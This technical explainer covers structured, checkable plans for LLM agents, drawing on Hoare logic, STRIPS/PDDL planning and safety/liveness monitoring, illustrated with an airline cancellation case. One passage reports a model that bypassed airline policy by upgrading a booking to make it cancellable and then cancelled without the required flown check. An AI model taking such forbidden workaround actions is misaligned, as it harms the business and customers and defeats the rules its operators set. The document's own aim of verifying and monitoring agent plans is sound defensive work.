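# Structured plans for LLM agents: tool-call steps, state checks and safety constraints

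## What a structured plan contains and where the idea comes from

A structured plan is a machine-readable set of steps that an AI agent, which uses a large language model (LLM) to choose its actions, intends to take to reach a goal. Each step usually specifies one piece of software to run, the values to give it, what must be true beforehand and what should be true afterwards. Because the plan is written before the agent acts, other software can check it against rules in advance and compare it with events as they happen. The idea draws on two older fields, program verification and automated planning, whose founding papers date from around 1970.

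LLM agents now change bookings, move money and edit files, and some of those actions are irreversible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that a model produces a plan from statistical patterns in its training data, not by sound inference. Such a plan can read fluently and still put data access before authentication. A person skimming the plan may well miss the error, but a program that checks the order of steps against a rule will catch it every time, provided someone has written the rule.

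### Agents, tools and state

An LLM agent consists of a model, a set of tools and the software that connects them. A tool is a function, such as a database lookup. In a tool call, the model requests a named function with given arguments, and the software runs the function and returns the result. The definition of an agent in *SOTERIA*, a system for checking agents' plans (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), also includes the external environment and a set of specifications of correct behaviour.

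Environment state is what is true in the systems that the tools read and change. Tracked state is the agent software's record of the environment state, built from tool results. The two can differ. In *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, a benchmark that simulates customer service, the agent learns about the airline's database only through tool calls. If a passenger boards a flight just after the agent has looked up the reservation, the environment state changes but the tracked state does not.

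A trace is the ordered record of the tool calls an agent has made, with their arguments and results. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do. Most methods for making agents follow rules compare the plan, the trace or both with a written requirement.

### The running example

A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123 and refund the fare. The customer booked it 12 hours ago for 240 dollars. The case comes from He and colleagues, apart from the fare, which is an invention. The agent has five tools:

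- `get_reservation` returns the reservation record, including the booking time and the amount paid.
- `check_no_flown` returns true if the customer has not yet flown any flight in the reservation.
- `hours_difference` returns the number of hours between two times.
- `cancel_reservation` cancels the whole reservation.
- `refund` pays a given amount back to the customer.

Four rules apply:

- **R1.** Before the agent cancels a reservation, `check_no_flown` must have returned true for that same reservation.
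- **R2.** The agent may cancel only within 24 hours of booking.
- **R3.** The refund amount must come from the reservation record.
- **R4.** After cancelling, the agent must read the reservation back.

R2 simplifies the airline policy in *τ-bench*, which also allows later cancellation of business-class tickets, flights the airline has cancelled, and some insured bookings. R4 adapts He and colleagues' rule that an agent must reread any file it has just written.

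The booking system enforces none of the four. This is realistic enough, since the *τ-bench* policy states that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. In one test by He and colleagues, a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The model had the policy in its prompt and no other safeguard. It upgraded one reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy does not permit, and then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had flown any part of them. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the final database matched the expected one.

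### Choosing each action in turn, or planning first

Many agents have no plan that software could check. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. At turn *t* the model receives the full history of observations and actions, (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and produces the next action aₜ. The model may also write a "thought", which is free text that changes nothing in the environment but is added to the history and so influences later choices.

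Working this way lets the agent base every choice on the latest facts. With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. But it was prone to loops in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. When the researchers examined 50 failed attempts at a question-answering task, they attributed 47% to reasoning errors, including these loops.

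The airline has a different problem, which is that when a ReAct agent calls `cancel_reservation`, there is no statement of its next steps that software can check. Software can confirm from the trace that R1 holds, but it cannot tell whether the read-back will follow or where the refund amount will come from. A ReAct thought may contain a plan, but only as unstructured text, and He and colleagues object that this style of reasoning leaves nothing that outside software can verify.

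The alternative is to make the agent write a plan first. The prompt in *PIVOT* (2026) requires a numbered plan before any tool call, with a tool for each step, on the grounds that agents without a plan tend to pick whatever tool looks relevant at the moment. Agents can then follow the plan more or less strictly. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes a "predefined" mode, in which the agent keeps to one fixed sequence even when a step fails, from a "sequential" mode, in which it may revise the remaining steps after each result.

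A fixed sequence of calls would not suit RES123, because the agent writes its plan before reading the record and does not yet know the booking's age. It would cancel the booking whether it was 12 or 26 hours old. The plan needs a guard, a true-or-false test that decides which branch to take. With guards, a plan can commit the agent in advance to a response for each result it might get. He and colleagues allow more flexibility. In their usual mode, the model writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation and may depart from the checked plan as long as no call breaks a rule.

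### Hoare's triple

The conditions attached to each step come from program verification. In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare set out to prove facts about programs from their text alone, by deduction. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a three-part statement that textbooks now write as

```
{P} C {Q}
```

The triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. The condition that C finishes matters for agents because a tool call that times out has not finished. If a cancellation call times out, the triple gives no information about whether the cancellation went through.

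Both conditions can be written in ordinary code instead of mathematical notation. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) write them as Python functions that return true or false. Their example is a function that finds the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list is not empty, and the postcondition is that the result belongs to the list and no member exceeds it. Without the second half of that postcondition, a faulty function that returns the smallest number would pass. A postcondition for `cancel_reservation` could be too weak in the same way if it checked only that a record was returned and not the reservation's status.

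Triples are useful for plans because they chain. Hoare's rule of composition states that if C₁ leads from P to Q, and C₂ leads from Q to R, then running C₁ and then C₂ leads from P to R. Suppose the `refund` tool works only on a cancelled reservation:

```
{RES123 is active}     cancel_reservation(RES123)  {RES123 is cancelled}
{RES123 is cancelled}  refund(RES123, 240)         {customer has 240 dollars back}
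```

The cancellation's postcondition is the refund's precondition, so the cancellation must come first. A program can detect the wrong order without accessing the booking system. Bertrand Meyer later brought preconditions and postconditions into everyday software development under the name "contracts", and a tool's precondition and postcondition together make up its tool contract.

### STRIPS operators and PDDL

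While Hoare asked whether a finished program did its job, planning researchers gave a machine a goal and had it find the program. At the Stanford Research Institute, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver for a robot that moved about and pushed boxes, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) published under the same title. STRIPS represents each thing the robot can do as an operator with a name, parameters, preconditions and two lists of effects. The add list holds the facts that become true, and the delete list holds those that stop being true or that the planner can no longer count on.

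In the modern version, which *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) sets out, a state is simply a set of facts. Applying an operator means removing the delete list from the set and then putting in the add list:

new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list

An operator for cancelling a reservation *r* might look like this:

```
operator:       cancel(r)
preconditions:  Active(r), Unflown(r)
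delete list:    Active(r)
add list:       Cancelled(r)

before:  Active(RES123), Unflown(RES123), Paid(RES123, 240), Active(RES456)
after:   Cancelled(RES123), Unflown(RES123), Paid(RES123, 240), Active(RES456)
```

Both preconditions are in the first state, so the operator applies. It removes one fact about RES123 and adds another. The operator does not mention the payment or the customer's other reservation, so they stay the same. Nilsson and Fikes chose this convention deliberately. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed an explicit axiom for everything an action left unchanged, such as the position of each box when the robot moved, and proving those facts again after every move was tedious.

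Real tools can violate this convention. If `cancel_reservation` also issued a refund without saying so, the operator above would not include the refund, and a plan that looked correct would pay the customer twice. The planner also assumes that any fact missing from the state is false, but a missing fact often means only that the agent hasn't checked it yet. With `Unflown(r)` as the precondition, the planner won't cancel a reservation until the agent has confirmed that it is unflown, whereas "not `Flown(r)`" would allow the cancellation without that check.

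Later planners needed a common notation. Drew McDermott and the committee of the 1998 planning competition supplied one in *PDDL* (1998), the manual of the Planning Domain Definition Language. *PDDL2.1*, a page from ICAPS, the conference behind the competition, describes PDDL as the standard language for planning domains. Its core is still STRIPS. According to Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners support only that part. The original language also included safety constraints, but ICAPS's *PDDL papers* records that the version for the 2000 competition left them out, along with other features that competitors had not used.

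LLM planners still borrow from this tradition. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), a model picks an action for each open goal and turns that action's unmet preconditions into new goals. When one action supplies a condition that another needs, the system records a causal link, which fixes their order.

### The fields of a plan

Recent systems differ in what they ask the model to write down. The *PIVOT* prompt wants the goal, a tool for each step, the dependencies between steps, a description of a successful result and a fallback in case of failure. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data from one request to the next, requires each tool step to give a name that matches the tool catalogue exactly and to fill in the tool's inputs field by field. He and colleagues attach contracts to the tools and constraints, meaning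 policy rules in a form that software can check, to the plan as a whole. Put together, the fields are these:

| Field | Entry for RES123 | During checking, software can | During execution, software can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | RES123 cancelled, fare refunded | test whether a path through the plan ends there | compare the final environment state with it |
| Tool | `refund` | reject a name that the catalogue lacks | run the named function and notice a departure from it |
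| Parameters | reservation RES123; amount from the record | check types and follow each value to its origin | fill in real values from earlier results |
| Dependencies | refund needs the lookup and the cancellation | find missing or circular steps | hold a step until the ones it needs have finished |
| Precondition | RES123 is active | prove that earlier steps establish it | test it just before the call and block the call if it fails |
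| Postcondition | status is "cancelled" | rely on it when examining later steps | compare it with the actual result |
| Constraints | R1 to R4 | search every branch for a violation | test each proposed call against the trace |
| Failure action | if any flight has been flown, refuse and explain | confirm that no branch leads nowhere | take the prepared branch |

A field supports these uses only if its content is precise enough. *PIVOT* lets the model describe a successful result in its own words, which may help the model later but gives a program nothing definite to test. A precise field can still be wrong. Any conclusion that software draws from a postcondition depends on the tool behaving as described, which He and colleagues list among the assumptions behind their guarantees.

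The constraints row catches errors that the other rows miss. He and colleagues show a plan for RES123 that looks up the reservation, computes its age, and cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old. Each call has valid inputs and every branch has a defined outcome. But the plan breaks R1 because it never calls `check_no_flown`, and software can detect this only by examining the sequence of calls.

### Safety and liveness

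R1 and R4 both concern the order of calls, yet software has to enforce them differently. R1 is a safety property, a rule that something bad never happens. R4 is a liveness property, a rule that something required happens eventually. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact by asking what can still happen after part of a run. Write α for the part so far and β for a possible continuation:

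- If a run breaks a safety property, it contains some α after which no β can repair the damage.
- For a liveness property, every α has at least one β that satisfies it.

If the agent calls `get_reservation` and then `cancel_reservation` without first calling `check_no_flown`, it violates R1, and no later call can undo the violation. A monitor therefore has to intervene before the cancellation runs. R2 and R3 are also safety properties.

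If a trace is correct up to and including the cancellation but the agent has not yet read the record back, R4 remains open because the next call could still satisfy it. A monitor cannot identify a violation at any single call, and it cannot force the agent to make the missing call by blocking others. Alpern and Schneider were considering endless runs, but an agent eventually stops, and if R4 is still unmet then, the run has definitely violated it. The monitor built by He and colleagues therefore checks safety rules before each call and liveness rules when the task ends. By then the agent may already have told the customer that all is well. With a plan, software can check before the first call that every branch containing a cancellation also contains a later read-back.

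Hoare's triple can also be divided into safety and liveness. Never finishing with the wrong result is a safety property of a program, and finishing at all is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a run combines a safety property and a liveness property. The customer's request requires that the agent never refund the wrong amount (safety) and that it eventually refund the right one (liveness). R1 to R4 do not cover the liveness requirement. An agent that calls no tools obeys all four rules but leaves RES123 unchanged, so software has to check the goal separately.

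## Choosing the form of the plan

Software can check R1 to R4 before any tool runs only if it can read the plan, and how much it can read depends on the form the model writes in. This section compares five forms: a numbered list in prose, a typed list or graph in JSON, a program in a restricted language, a state machine with guards, and a PDDL problem that a classical planner solves. The table shows what software can check in advance in each form.

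| Form | Tool names and types | Order | Data flow | Branches | Every path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose list | no | only the numbering | no | no | no |
| JSON list or graph | yes | yes | yes, through placeholders | has none | yes, since every run makes the same calls |
| Restricted program | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if all loops are bounded |
| Guarded state machine | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if it has no cycles |
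| PDDL problem | yes, against a domain file | the planner sets it | true-or-false facts only | has none | one path, as correct as the files behind it |

The examples below all cover the same part of the RES123 plan. The agent looks up the reservation, checks that the customer has flown none of it, and calculates its age. It then cancels the reservation if it is at most 24 hours old and otherwise declines.

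### A numbered list in prose

```
1. Look up reservation RES123.
2. Make sure the customer has not flown any part of it.
3. Work out how many hours ago the customer booked.
4. If that is 24 or less, cancel. Otherwise decline and explain.
```

A person can follow this plan, including the condition in step 4, but a program gets only four strings of text, with nothing to identify the tool step 2 needs or to show that step 4 depends on step 3. Another component must turn the sentences into tool calls. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to agents that plan before acting, describes two ways to do this. A small model can match each sentence to a tool and its parameters, or a full ReAct agent can take each sentence as an objective. Either way, the calls are determined only during execution, so the whole plan can't be checked beforehand.

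Prose also leaves the level of detail to the model. In web tasks, *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that prose plans often left out implicit requirements or included low-level assumptions that might not hold. About 60.6% of the steps in prose plans matched a step in a human-written plan, compared with 67.7% of the steps in PDDL plans.

Writing a plan in prose can help the model that carries it out. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) compared numbered prose steps under headings with a layout built on structural delimiters. When the small model Qwen3-8B followed the plans in a household game, prose raised its success rate from 44.0% to 61.9% with one planner and from 45.5% to 67.9% with another. The layout made little difference for the much stronger Sonnet 5, whose success rate stayed between 94% and 97%.

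Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (*Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, 2026) tested plans written as numbered lists, checklists, pseudocode and narratives on 158 web tasks. They chose tasks that a baseline agent without a planner had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. GPT-4.1-mini generally did best when following narratives and Qwen2.5-VL when following checklists, but the differences were small. With GPT-4.1-mini as both planner and executor, narratives led to at least one success on eight tasks (5.1%) and checklists on seven (4.4%).

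A prose plan is good enough when a person will read it and the agent can undo its mistakes, but cancelling a reservation doesn't meet both conditions.

### A typed list or dependency graph

```
[{"id": 1, "tool": "get_reservation",
  "args": {"rid": "RES123"}, "needs": []},
 {"id": 2, "tool": "check_no_flown",
  "args": {"rid": "RES123"}, "needs": []},
 {"id": 3, "tool": "hours_difference",
  "args": {"from": "$1.booked_at", "to": "NOW"}, "needs": [1]},
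 {"id": 4, "tool": "cancel_reservation",
  "args": {"rid": "RES123"}, "needs": [2, 3]}]
```

Here `$1.booked_at` is a placeholder for a value that the first call will return, and `needs` lists the calls that must finish first. Software can reject a plan that names a nonexistent tool, passes an argument of the wrong type or contains a circular dependency. It can also trace where values come from, as R3 requires, and so distinguish a refund amount taken from the record (`$1.amount_paid`) from one typed in directly (`240`).

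This form dates from the first wave of LLM planners in 2023. *HuggingGPT* (2023), which used ChatGPT to hand out work to other AI models, gave each task four fields: its type, an identifier, the tasks it depended on and its arguments. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, had the model write all the steps before seeing any tool result, with numbered evidence variables as placeholders. Their main aim was to save tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. A ReAct agent sends the model the whole history again at every step. Suppose the question, instructions and examples take F tokens, each step adds h tokens to the history, and the task needs k steps. The formulas in *ReWOO* then reduce to roughly this:

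```
ReAct:   k·F + h·k(k − 1)/2
ReWOO:   2·F + h·k
```

ReWOO needs only two main calls to the model, one to plan and one to write the answer. With F = 1,000, h = 200 and k = 5, ReAct reads 7,000 tokens and ReWOO about 3,000. At ten steps the figures are 19,000 and 4,000. Averaged over six benchmarks with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. These were question-answering tasks, though, where a badly planned call wastes money but can't do something like cancel a customer's flight.

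*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMCompiler, which has two features that ReWOO lacked. It runs independent calls at the same time, so calls 1 and 2 above would start together, and it can send results back to the planner for a new graph. Compared with ReAct, it was up to 3.7 times faster, up to 6.7 times cheaper and up to about 9% more accurate. LLMCompiler can also start the first calls while the model is still writing the later ones, which made it up to 1.3 times faster on one benchmark. A developer who wants to check the whole plan before any call runs can't use this feature, because some calls will run before the model has written the last step.

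Models do not always keep to a required format. *LexiCon* (2025) asked four models for plans as lists of formal actions. OpenAI's o3 broke the format in at most 3% of plans in any test, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 10% to 96%, depending on the domain and the number of constraints. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always complied, except in a household domain where it failed 70% to 81% of the time. All four models are now old, and developers can prevent malformed output. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) constrained the model's decoding so that it could produce only a JSON sequence of tool calls. This guarantees a readable plan, but the plan can still be wrong, for example if the model leaves out `check_no_flown`.

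### Why a flat list cannot hold the 24-hour rule

The JSON plan above has no guard, so it cancels the booking no matter how old the booking is. This is a more serious fault than any formatting error. Call 4 "needs" call 3, but that only requires call 3 to finish, not to return 24 or less. Call 2 can also return false without stopping the plan.

A fifth entry for declining would not help, because the agent would then both cancel and decline. A flat list and a dependency graph each specify a single set of calls, though the graph lets their order vary as far as the dependencies allow. Neither can express the 24-hour rule, which requires one set with the cancellation and another without it.

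There are three ways to handle the 24-hour rule. If the airline allows changes to the tool, a developer could replace `cancel_reservation` with a version that refuses old bookings. The agent could plan only as far as call 3 and write the rest after seeing the number. Or the plan could include the condition. Kim and colleagues suggest writing simple if-else choices into the plan in advance and returning to the planner when the branching is more complex. By that standard, the 24-hour rule belongs in the plan, so the plan needs a more expressive form than a list.

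A flat list suits jobs in which the next call doesn't depend on the result of the previous one, such as collecting figures from several databases and adding them up.

### A program in a restricted language

```
resv    = get_reservation("RES123")
unflown = check_no_flown("RES123")
hours   = hours_difference(resv.booked_at, NOW)
if unflown and hours <= 24:
    cancel_reservation("RES123")
    return "cancelled"
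else:
    return "declined"
```

The plan now has a place for the condition, and the two outcomes are mutually exclusive. Software can trace `resv.booked_at` from the lookup to the time calculation and inspect both branches for a missing check.

Restricting the plan language matters because a program in full Python could open files, assemble a tool's name from pieces of text or loop forever, and no checker can predict what every program will do. A plan language can exclude all of this and keep assignments, tool calls, conditions and loops over finite lists. CaMeL, a defence against injected instructions, uses plans written in a restricted Python of this sort. The restriction also rules out some legitimate plans, such as one that keeps asking the customer for a date until a flight is available.

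Code also takes more words than a list. *PGPO* (2025) compared plans for the same household task, found executable code more verbose than pseudocode, and favoured pseudocode as a balance between rigour and brevity. But pseudocode has no interpreter, so a model must again decide what each line means. Valid code can still be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. For example, writing `or` instead of `and` in the condition above would let the agent cancel a reservation that the customer had already partly flown.

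A restricted program is the natural choice when the plan involves arithmetic or repeats the same steps for many items, such as cancelling every eligible reservation in a customer's account.

### A state machine with guards

A state machine divides a plan into named stages, or states, and lists the permitted moves between them, or transitions. SOTERIA, the system by He and colleagues, requires its plans in this form. In its language, with simplified names, the RES123 plan looks like this:

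```
def cancel_booking(rid: str, now: str):

    @state
    def look_up():
        resv = call(get_reservation, rid)
        goto(flown_check)

    @state
    def flown_check():
        unflown = call(check_no_flown, rid)
        goto(age_check)

    @state
    def age_check():
        hours = call(hours_difference, resv.booked_at, now)
        goto(decide)

    @state
    def decide():
        if unflown and hours <= 24:
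            goto(do_cancel)
        else:
            goto(refuse)

    @state
    def do_cancel():
        result = call(cancel_reservation, rid)
        goto(finished)

    accepting(finished)
    halting(refuse)
```

Execution starts in `look_up`. Its single transition calls a tool, stores the result in the variable `resv` and moves to `flown_check`. Variables stay visible in later states, so `age_check` can use the booking time. Each variable has a type, such as text, number or list.

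A transition can contain a guard, at most one action, any number of variable updates, and a `goto` that names the next state. The one-action limit puts a state between any two tool calls, and a checker can work out what must be true there. The limit also makes the plan easy to compare with a trace, since each transition accounts for at most one call.

The guards are in `decide`. A transition is enabled when its guard is true, and the agent may take only enabled transitions. If the booking is 12 hours old and nothing has been flown, only the transition to `do_cancel` is enabled. At 26 hours, only the transition to `refuse` is enabled. The `else` ensures that some transition is always enabled. If the model had written two guards, `hours < 24` and `hours > 24`, the agent would be stuck when a booking was exactly 24 hours old. Software can find this gap before execution.

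The plan can end in an accepting state, which means that the agent has completed the task, or in a halting state, which means that it cannot safely continue. For a 26-hour-old booking, the agent should stop at `refuse`, even though the customer does not get what they asked for. The distinction lets a larger plan that contains this one go on to the refund after `finished` and pass the customer to a human after `refuse`.

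An action can call a tool, run another plan, apply an operation to the items in a list that meet some condition, or ask the model a question and require the answer to pass a test. For example, a plan for a new booking might ask the model to pick the flights and require that each has enough seats for the party.

SOTERIA rejects any plan with a cycle, so a transition can never lead back to an earlier state. This keeps the number of paths finite, but it also means a plan can't retry a step until it works.

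Models often fail to write correct plans in this form. When GPT-5.4-mini had to write each airline plan in one piece, only 23.3% passed all of SOTERIA's checks at the first attempt. With a library of ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures, 48.5% passed at the first attempt and 95.6% after up to eight retries. These numbers are not comparable with the formatting errors in *LexiCon*, because a SOTERIA plan must also obey the airline's policy to pass. The effort makes sense for procedures like cancellation, which have a few known outcomes and involve actions the agent cannot undo.

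Other agent software also uses state machines, including StateFlow, a research system from 2024, and LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain. He et al. point out that neither has a formal semantics suited to verification, which would define every construct exactly enough for software to derive all possible runs. In LangGraph, a node can contain any Python function, so the diagram may show an arrow from "decide" to "cancel" while the rule for taking it is in ordinary code.

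Software can still check the shape of such a diagram. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that extracts a simplified graph from LangGraph and three similar frameworks. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule requiring human approval. Such a check could confirm that `check_no_flown` comes before the cancellation on every route, but it would also need the guard to confirm that the agent cancels only when `check_no_flown` returned true.

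### A PDDL problem for a classical planner

In the last form, the model does not write the steps at all. It writes the starting facts and the goal:

```
(:objects RES123 - reservation)
(:init (active RES123) (unflown RES123) (within-24h RES123))
(:goal (cancelled RES123))
```

A separate domain file defines the operators, including a `cancel` operator whose preconditions are the three facts in the `:init` line. A classical planner searches for a sequence of operators that leads from those facts to the goal. Most classical planners are sound and complete, so they return only sequences that respect the preconditions, and they find one if one exists.

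*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this division of labour and tested it with GPT-4 on seven robot domains of 20 tasks each. In a block-stacking domain, the planner solved 90% of tasks from GPT-4's problem files, whereas GPT-4 solved 30% when it wrote the plans itself. In a warehouse domain the figures were 85% and 25%, and in a floor-painting domain both methods scored zero. Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files, such as one that left the floor tiles unconnected. The method also needs an expert to supply the domain file, and it solved no tasks in any domain without a worked example of a problem file.

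If the model omits a fact, the worst result is usually that the planner finds no solution. Inventing a fact is worse. If the model writes `(unflown RES123)` without checking, the planner will produce a cancellation plan that is valid according to the problem file, even if that fact is false. Models have often got such files wrong. On the Planetarium benchmark, which Dantas and colleagues discuss, 96.1% of GPT-4o's problem files were valid PDDL but only 24.8% described the right problem, and the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

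Later work has narrowed the gap. *PDDLCoder* (2026), in which an agent uses tools to write PDDL, reports a success rate of 89.6%, against 45.3% and 34.9% for adapted versions of two earlier PDDL-writing methods. Two methods in which the model planned directly scored 74.5% and 69.8%, so using a classical planner was worse than planning directly unless the translation was good. That ranking did not always hold for other models.

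PDDL does not solve the 24-hour rule problem either. A classical plan is a flat sequence, and a classical operator has one outcome, so a planner that included `check_no_flown` as a step would have to assume the check passed. The agent therefore has to run the checks before planning and turn the results into facts. He and colleagues also note that LLM+P works with simple predicates and lacks richer data types, so other software must compare 12 with 24 before the planner receives `within-24h`. If the booking is too old, the fact is missing, the planner finds no plan, and the agent declines.

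A classical planner adds a lot of complexity for a single cancellation. It is worth using when many steps compete for the same resources and the right order is hard to find, as in scheduling crews or moving goods around a warehouse.

### No common representation

Dantas and colleagues found no standard form that preserves both what a plan means and the structure that formal analysis needs. The studies they surveyed represent plans as ReAct-style traces of thoughts and actions, prose with embedded tool calls, or LangGraph-style graphs. Most research on runtime monitoring uses traces, while graphs are the easiest to analyse before deployment. None of the three forms allows both a complete check in advance and open-ended planning.

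The form of a plan largely determines which checker developers can use. To reuse the SOTERIA plan for RES123 with a tool that reads only graph shapes, a developer would have to translate it and would lose the 24-hour guard.

### A complete plan or one that grows

Whatever the form, the agent can write the whole plan at the start or extend it as results arrive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, associates complete plans with predictable environments and more interleaving of planning and action with less certain ones. The usual argument for working step by step is that a complete plan fails as soon as something unexpected happens.

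Otani and colleagues tested that argument with four models on five question-answering datasets. One version of the agent wrote a complete list of calls and replanned only when a call failed. The other chose each call after seeing the last result. Tools, examples and the rest of the prompt were the same. Accuracy was similar in most settings, but on one dataset Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.5% with complete plans and 69.1% step by step, and on another Qwen3-235B scored 51.7% with complete plans and 61.5% step by step. The complete plans generally used between a third and half as many input tokens.

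The researchers also measured each task's depth, the longest chain of dependent calls, and its breadth, the number of calls divided by the depth. The JSON plan for RES123 has four calls and a depth of three, so its breadth is 4/3. Accuracy fell for both versions as tasks got deeper and broader, and working step by step did not consistently limit the drop. Working step by step could also make an agent less flexible. On one dataset, Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call in 45.5% of tasks when it worked step by step, but in only 5.9% when it wrote complete plans. Otani and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to change its strategy when it has to rewrite the whole remaining plan.

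These results do not carry over directly to the airline, because in the tests on structured databases the agent made a new plan only when a call returned no valid result. A result of 26 hours is valid and would not trigger a new plan, so a complete plan for RES123 still needs its guards. Guards work when the possible results are few and known in advance, as with R1 and R2. Otherwise, as when a customer asks which other flights are available, the agent has to look first and plan afterwards. Otani and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks and accept that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploration.

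Evidence from web tasks is mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Zambrano and colleagues found that an agent that rewrote its plan at every step solved 9.5% of the hard tasks at least once, against 5.7% with a fixed numbered list. But it succeeded in only 39% of runs on the tasks it could solve, against 53% with the fixed list. Multiplying the two figures gives overall success rates of 3.7% and 3.0%, both lower than the 5.5% for a fixed narrative plan. The fixed plans also came from a separate planner, while the other agent did its own planning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replanning.

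An agent may not follow its plan, even if the plan is complete. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* describes a common setup in which a planner hands its plan to an ordinary ReAct agent and the software does not enforce the plan.

A compromise is to fix the outline of the plan and leave the details open. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, ICAPS 2026 workshop) describes a travel-booking system in which a classical planner decides the sequence of bookings and an LLM agent makes each one. The agent can consider details that the planner's PDDL model omits, such as the budget, and choose a cheaper hotel than the one in the plan. A second LLM agent then translates the actual booking into a PDDL fact, and the planner recalculates the remaining steps. If the second agent records the wrong fact, the planner will base every later step on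 it. The paper is a demonstration and reports no benchmark figures.

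## Refining a goal into ordered steps with parameters

Whatever form the plan takes, the model still has to work out its contents. For the airline agent, that means turning "cancel RES123 and refund me" into tool calls with the right arguments in the right order. The work has six parts:

1. State the goal as a test on the final environment state.
2. Split the goal into subgoals until a single tool call can achieve each one.
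3. Choose a tool for each subgoal.
4. Order the steps by what each needs from earlier ones.
5. Fill in the parameters and record where each value comes from.
6. Mark every value that is still unknown.

### The goal as a test

A goal like "resolve the customer's request" gives software nothing to check. For RES123, the test can build the state that the database should end in and compare it with the real one:

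```
def goal_met(before, after):
    expected = deepcopy(before)
    r = expected.reservations["RES123"]
    r.status = "cancelled"
    expected.refunds.append(("RES123", r.amount_paid))
    return after == expected
```

The last line compares everything, so the test fails if the agent refunds the fare twice or also cancels the customer's other reservation, RES456. In a live system other people change the database too, so a practical version would compare only the agent's own changes. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) takes this approach for tasks that change data. The agent's successful changes must match the expected ones exactly, including how many times each occurs.

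Testing the agent's reply instead can give a very different result. In 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash rarely ran any tools, yet it scored 63.4% when a program looked for words from a reference text in its answers. On the same runs, it scored 5.6% when Gurram's software checked the tools called, their arguments, the resulting state and the values reported.

The goal also has to cover cases where the agent should refuse. In the cancellation plan by He and colleagues, the postcondition is that the reservation is cancelled, or unchanged if the policy does not permit cancellation. Without that condition, a test would accept either result in every case, and so would pass an agent that did nothing for a customer entitled to a refund.

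### Splitting the goal into subgoals

The older model of this refinement is the hierarchical task network (HTN), which planning researchers developed in the 1970s. An HTN contains primitive tasks, which a single operator can carry out, and compound tasks, which need a method. A method lists subtasks, their order and the conditions under which it applies. The planner replaces compound tasks with their subtasks until only primitive tasks remain. If a chosen method doesn't lead to a complete plan, the planner goes back and tries another.

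```
cancel_and_refund(r)  →  check_eligible(r), cancel_and_confirm(r), refund_fare(r)
check_eligible(r)     →  get_reservation(r), check_no_flown(r), hours_difference(...)
cancel_and_confirm(r) →  cancel_reservation(r), get_reservation(r)
refund_fare(r)        →  refund(r, ...)
```

A STRIPS planner may combine operators in any sequence that reaches the goal, while an HTN planner considers only sequences that its methods can produce. If the only method for cancelling ends with a second `get_reservation`, every cancellation plan includes the read-back that R4 requires. However, someone has to write the methods, and the planner can't produce a plan for a request that no method covers.

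An LLM can break down a request nobody foresaw, but it may leave out necessary steps. He et al. combine this flexibility with predefined plans by having the model assemble ready-made sub-plans, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding.

An agent that uses HTN planning still needs a goal test. An HTN planner starts from a task to perform, so the agent can finish every subtask but leave the database in the wrong state, for example if a method omits the refund.

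### Ordering the steps

The full plan for RES123 has six steps. Dollar signs mark placeholders, as in the JSON plan.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Source of each argument | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_reservation` | `RES123` | user | nothing |
| 2 | `check_no_flown` | `RES123` | user | nothing |
| 3 | `hours_difference` | `$1.booked_at`, `NOW` | result of step 1; constant set when the plan starts | 1 |
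| 4 | `cancel_reservation` | `RES123` | user | 2 and 3, if 2 returned true and 3 returned 24 or less |
| 5 | `get_reservation` | `RES123` | user | 4 |
| 6 | `refund` | `RES123`, `$1.amount_paid` | user; result of step 1 | 1 and 5, if 5 shows the status "cancelled" |

If either condition for step 4 fails, the agent declines and explains why.

Step 4, the cancellation, has to wait for steps 2 and 3 because R1 and R2 require that order. The plan must state those dependencies explicitly. The cancellation's only argument comes from the customer, so a planner that ordered steps only by data flow could put it first.

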